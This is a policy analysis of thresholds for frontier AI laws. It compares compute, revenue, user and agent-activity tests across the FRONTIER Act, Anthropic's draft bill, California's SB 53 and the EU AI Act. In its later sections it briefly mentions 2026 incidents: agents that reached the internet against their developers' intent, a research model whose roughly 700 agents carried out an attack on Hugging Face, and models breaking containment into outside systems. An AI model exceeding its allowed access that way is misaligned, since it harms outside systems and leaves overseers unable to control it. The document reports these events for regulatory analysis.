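Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the first of these proposals, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. The bill grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which had used a revenue threshold, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats its author's earlier complaint that the draft let a rich laboratory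 with no revenue train frontier models without any obligations.

The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has three tiers. The table compares them with the framework Anthropic published in June.

| Proposal and tier | Training compute | Further condition | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act, large | The same | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Preceding 36 months |
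| FRONTIER Act, very large | The same | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Preceding 36 months |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 operations | More than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research and development spending | One year |

Every frontier developer would have to publish a report when it deploys a new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. Large developers would also need a safety framework, a yearly independent audit and registration. Very large ones, roughly five companies by the LessWrong post's estimate, would have to keep a licensed outside verifier with continuous access to their records.

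The bill counts money spent on developing, training, securing and evaluating AI, however the company accounts for it. A company therefore can't lower its total by spreading the cost of a data center over several years.

The 36-month period brings fast-growing companies into the tier sooner. A developer whose sales grow tenfold a year and reach an annual rate of $500 million at the end of March would enter California's heavier tier the following January. Its sales over the preceding three years would have passed $50 million around the August before it reached that rate. Because the bill checks the figures on the first day of every month, the developer would have become a large developer under the bill that September, 16 months earlier than in California, assuming it had already spent $1 billion on AI. A developer whose sales collapsed could also stay in the tier for up to three years, which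 makes sense if customers are still running its agents.

But a company has to meet both conditions. A laboratory that spends $2 billion a year on research and sells nothing wouldn't be a large developer, unless interest on its savings counts as revenue. The bill therefore only partly fixes the problem that the LessWrong post describes. The laboratory would have to file incident reports, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but it would not need a safety framework. Anthropic's framework would cover this laboratory because spending alone is enough to qualify.

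Unlike California's revenue test, neither test would put full duties on a manufacturer with $20 billion in revenue that had spent $150 million on one frontier model and little else on AI.

The bill also appears to contain a drafting error. It defines affiliates by control "through an intermediary", so, read literally, it might not count a direct parent company's revenue.

### A threshold that can only rise

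The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would review the thresholds at least every two years. The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them.

The Under Secretary's power to raise the threshold but not lower it fits badly with the bill's own standard, which is that the thresholds should cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train when the law passes, and better methods halve that number every year. Two years later it takes 5 × 10^25, and a company that trains a model with that capability is no longer a frontier developer. The Under Secretary would need Congress to bring the company back under the law. The benefit of the restriction is that a small company below the threshold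 knows that no official can lower it to reach them.

The bill's thresholds would matter more than California's because the bill would displace state rules on the same subjects. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the bill targets. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action since the bill was introduced and referred to committee on the same day.

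### Anthropic's draft and the objection from David Sacks

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic was circulating a draft bill of its own in Congress. A spokesperson told Reuters that it represented the proposals in the company's framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The law firm Baker Botts also relies on the framework to describe who would be covered, in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). (In the Senate, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a separate bill on catastrophic risks, The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports.)

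David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to the proposed compute threshold on 17 October. He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He repeated the objection on 30 November, saying that leading models now take about 10^27 operations, 100 times the proposed threshold. He argued that the costs would fall on smaller developers and could give better-funded laboratories an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

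He is right about the compute threshold on its own. At $2 an hour for an Nvidia A100, training a model with 10^25 operations would cost about $18 million if the chips ran at their rated speed. Real runs cost more, but a well-funded startup can already pay for one, and the price will fall.

The framework's second condition answers most of this objection. A startup that had spent $18 million on a training run would have no obligations until it earned more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spent more than $1 billion a year on research. If the draft bill keeps that condition, the companies it comes to cover will be large. Sacks could still reply that in ten years many ordinary software companies may earn $500 million from AI and train models above 10^25 operations. The compute threshold would then exclude few companies, and a law meant for frontier laboratories would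 mostly apply to big software firms.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered him on this point. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes at length a statement from Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino responded to four criticisms of the draft, which concerned the override of state laws, the court's power to block models, the level of harm that counts as catastrophic, and whether the draft took account of the summer's incidents. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company has said it will revise the draft, but that followed complaints from safety advocates that it was too weak.

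In August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had answered the broader charge of writing rules to suit large companies. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he says the company tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier developers. A year earlier, its co-founder Jack Clark had also argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help the whole industry, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

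This reflects a disagreement about the purpose of a compute threshold. If the aim is to regulate the few most advanced companies, the threshold should rise as they use more compute, and 10^25 is out of date, but a threshold meant to catch any model that could help someone build a weapon should fall as training becomes more efficient. Anthropic (2026) leans toward the second view, noting in its framework that dangerous models may come to need less compute and suggesting that a capability threshold may eventually make sense.

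The framework recommends that an agency review the criteria at least once a year. The draft bill probably gives an agency little power to act on such a review. In comments quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called rulemaking "almost nonexistent" in the draft and "very strong" in the FRONTIER Act. He added that someone who distrusts the executive branch might reasonably want less rulemaking.

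### Who can change the existing laws

The Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, lists which companies the law should cover among California's early design choices. The Act fixes the definitions, so the state agencies that carry it out can't change them on their own. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which its subtitle describes as governing "the most powerful AI models". That description fits the compute threshold in the laws' shared test, but the revenue threshold applies to companies.

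California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must favor simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. These criteria are much like those in the state's expert report. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Any change would need a new law.

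The European Commission can update Annex XIII, and it can amend the 10^25 threshold by delegated act to keep it in line with the state of the art. It can raise or lower either the threshold or the figure in Annex XIII. It has gathered expert studies on measuring compute and reach, but the studies haven't yet led to a new number.

In its comments on the draft of California's expert report, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) recommended several measures to help keep thresholds up to date, including a statement of purpose, periodic reviews, and a body with the information and expertise to update them. California has a statement of purpose and periodic reviews, but the department can only advise. The Commission can change its thresholds but has no user counts on which to base a new one. The FRONTIER Act has a statement of purpose, a review schedule, and an official who can change the thresholds,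 but only in one direction.

### Four designs, applied to agents

The proposals and existing laws combine compute, money and users in different ways. A law could also count what agents do. The table compares the four designs, using the 2026 incidents as test cases. "Covers" means only that the developer would owe some duties.

| Design | When someone can first measure it | Who can check it | How a company can avoid it | What it covers among the 2026 events |
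|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone (10^26) | Before training, as an estimate | Companies that rent out the chips | Use more efficient training, distill a larger model, or license one | Probably both OpenAI models in the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. Not OpenClaw |
| Compute and revenue (10^26 and $500 million) | After the year ends | Auditors and tax authorities | Sell little, or license a model | OpenAI and Anthropic, for the same incidents. Not OpenClaw |
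| Compute or users (the EU's 10^25, or designation for reach) | Compute before training, users after release | Chip owners for compute, and whoever holds the customer records for users | Keep the model off the EU market, or for the user count, distribute it without accounts | GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's models if they were on the EU market. Probably not the unreleased models, and not OpenClaw |
| Agent activity (runs, tool calls or outside actions) | From the first run, including tests | The developer, its hosts, and an auditor with access to logs | Combine many tasks in one run, or run open models locally | OpenAI and Anthropic, if the law adds up all their agents. OpenClaw only where its use passes through a company that keeps logs |

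Of these tests, only compute alone would put the duties on a secretive laboratory with no revenue, no product and few agents. It applies at the earliest point, but it treats a model that nobody uses the same as one that runs a million agents. Adding a revenue condition would exclude that laboratory and so worsen coverage of internal agents. Unlike compute alone, the EU's design can miss an agent that does damage inside a company whose model never reaches the market.

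An activity count comes closest of the four to measuring exposure. If a law covered any company whose agents complete more than 100,000 runs a month, including its own tests, it would cover a laboratory with no customers whose agents completed 5,000 runs a day, or 150,000 a month. It would not cover a chatbot company with a million users and no agents, because that company's count would be zero.

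The number of agent runs depends on how a customer divides the work. Processing 1,000 invoices takes one run if a single agent gets the whole list, but 1,000 runs if the customer starts an agent for each invoice. If duties depended on the number of runs, companies would have a reason to use a single agent, which would work longer with less supervision. A count of tool calls is harder to manipulate in this way, and the model's developer can usually see them, whereas Anthropic couldn't reliably group its API customers' requests into runs. But one command can contact thousands of servers, so a count of tool calls can still miss most outside actions.

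A threshold of 100,000 runs a month, applied to each model separately, might have excluded the research model that led the Hugging Face attack, because the attack involved about 700 agents. A threshold low enough to include that model would also cover a great many harmless products.

A count of outside actions would probably have failed in the summer's incidents, even though outside actions seem the right thing to count. OpenAI had not meant its agents to have internet access, and Anthropic didn't know its tests had it. Each company would have reported zero outside actions from those tests, in good faith, until it searched its logs. Unlike compute or revenue, a count of outside actions is only as accurate as the developer's monitoring, and the developers with the worst monitoring would report the lowest numbers.

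### The case for leaving the tests alone

The best argument for keeping the present American tests is that they covered the right companies. The developers in every known incident had revenue well above $500 million. The gap in California was SB 53's narrow definition of an incident, which no change to the revenue threshold would have fixed. The FRONTIER Act would close it, because its definition includes loss of control of a model even if no one is hurt. Cimino says Anthropic's draft also requires a report when a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems. Either definition could be added to the state laws without changing the threshold.

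The tests are also easy to apply. A company can determine from its accounts whether it is covered for the whole year, and a regulator can check this without reading log files or understanding what an agent run is. Lawyers who disagree about the meaning of gross revenue will still agree about nearly every company, but they might never agree about how many actions an agent took. A threshold that changed every year to follow the technology would lose much of this simplicity, since companies would have to keep working out whether they were covered, and every revision would reopen the current dispute between Sacks and Anthropic.

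An imprecise threshold does less harm when the duties it triggers are light. According to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, OpenAI's and Anthropic's endorsements of Illinois's SB 315 suggest that the companies don't expect the bill to be onerous. Once a company is covered, audits and incident reports can provide information about its agents that revenue figures don't.

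The weak point is that all of these duties start only after a company crosses the threshold. If the duties are as light as their supporters think, exempting a small developer saves it very little, which somewhat weakens the argument for a high threshold. The exemption is hardest to defend for a laboratory that has billions of dollars and no sales. Anthropic's "or" would cover that laboratory by adding research spending as an alternative test, and would leave the $500 million test unchanged for everyone else.
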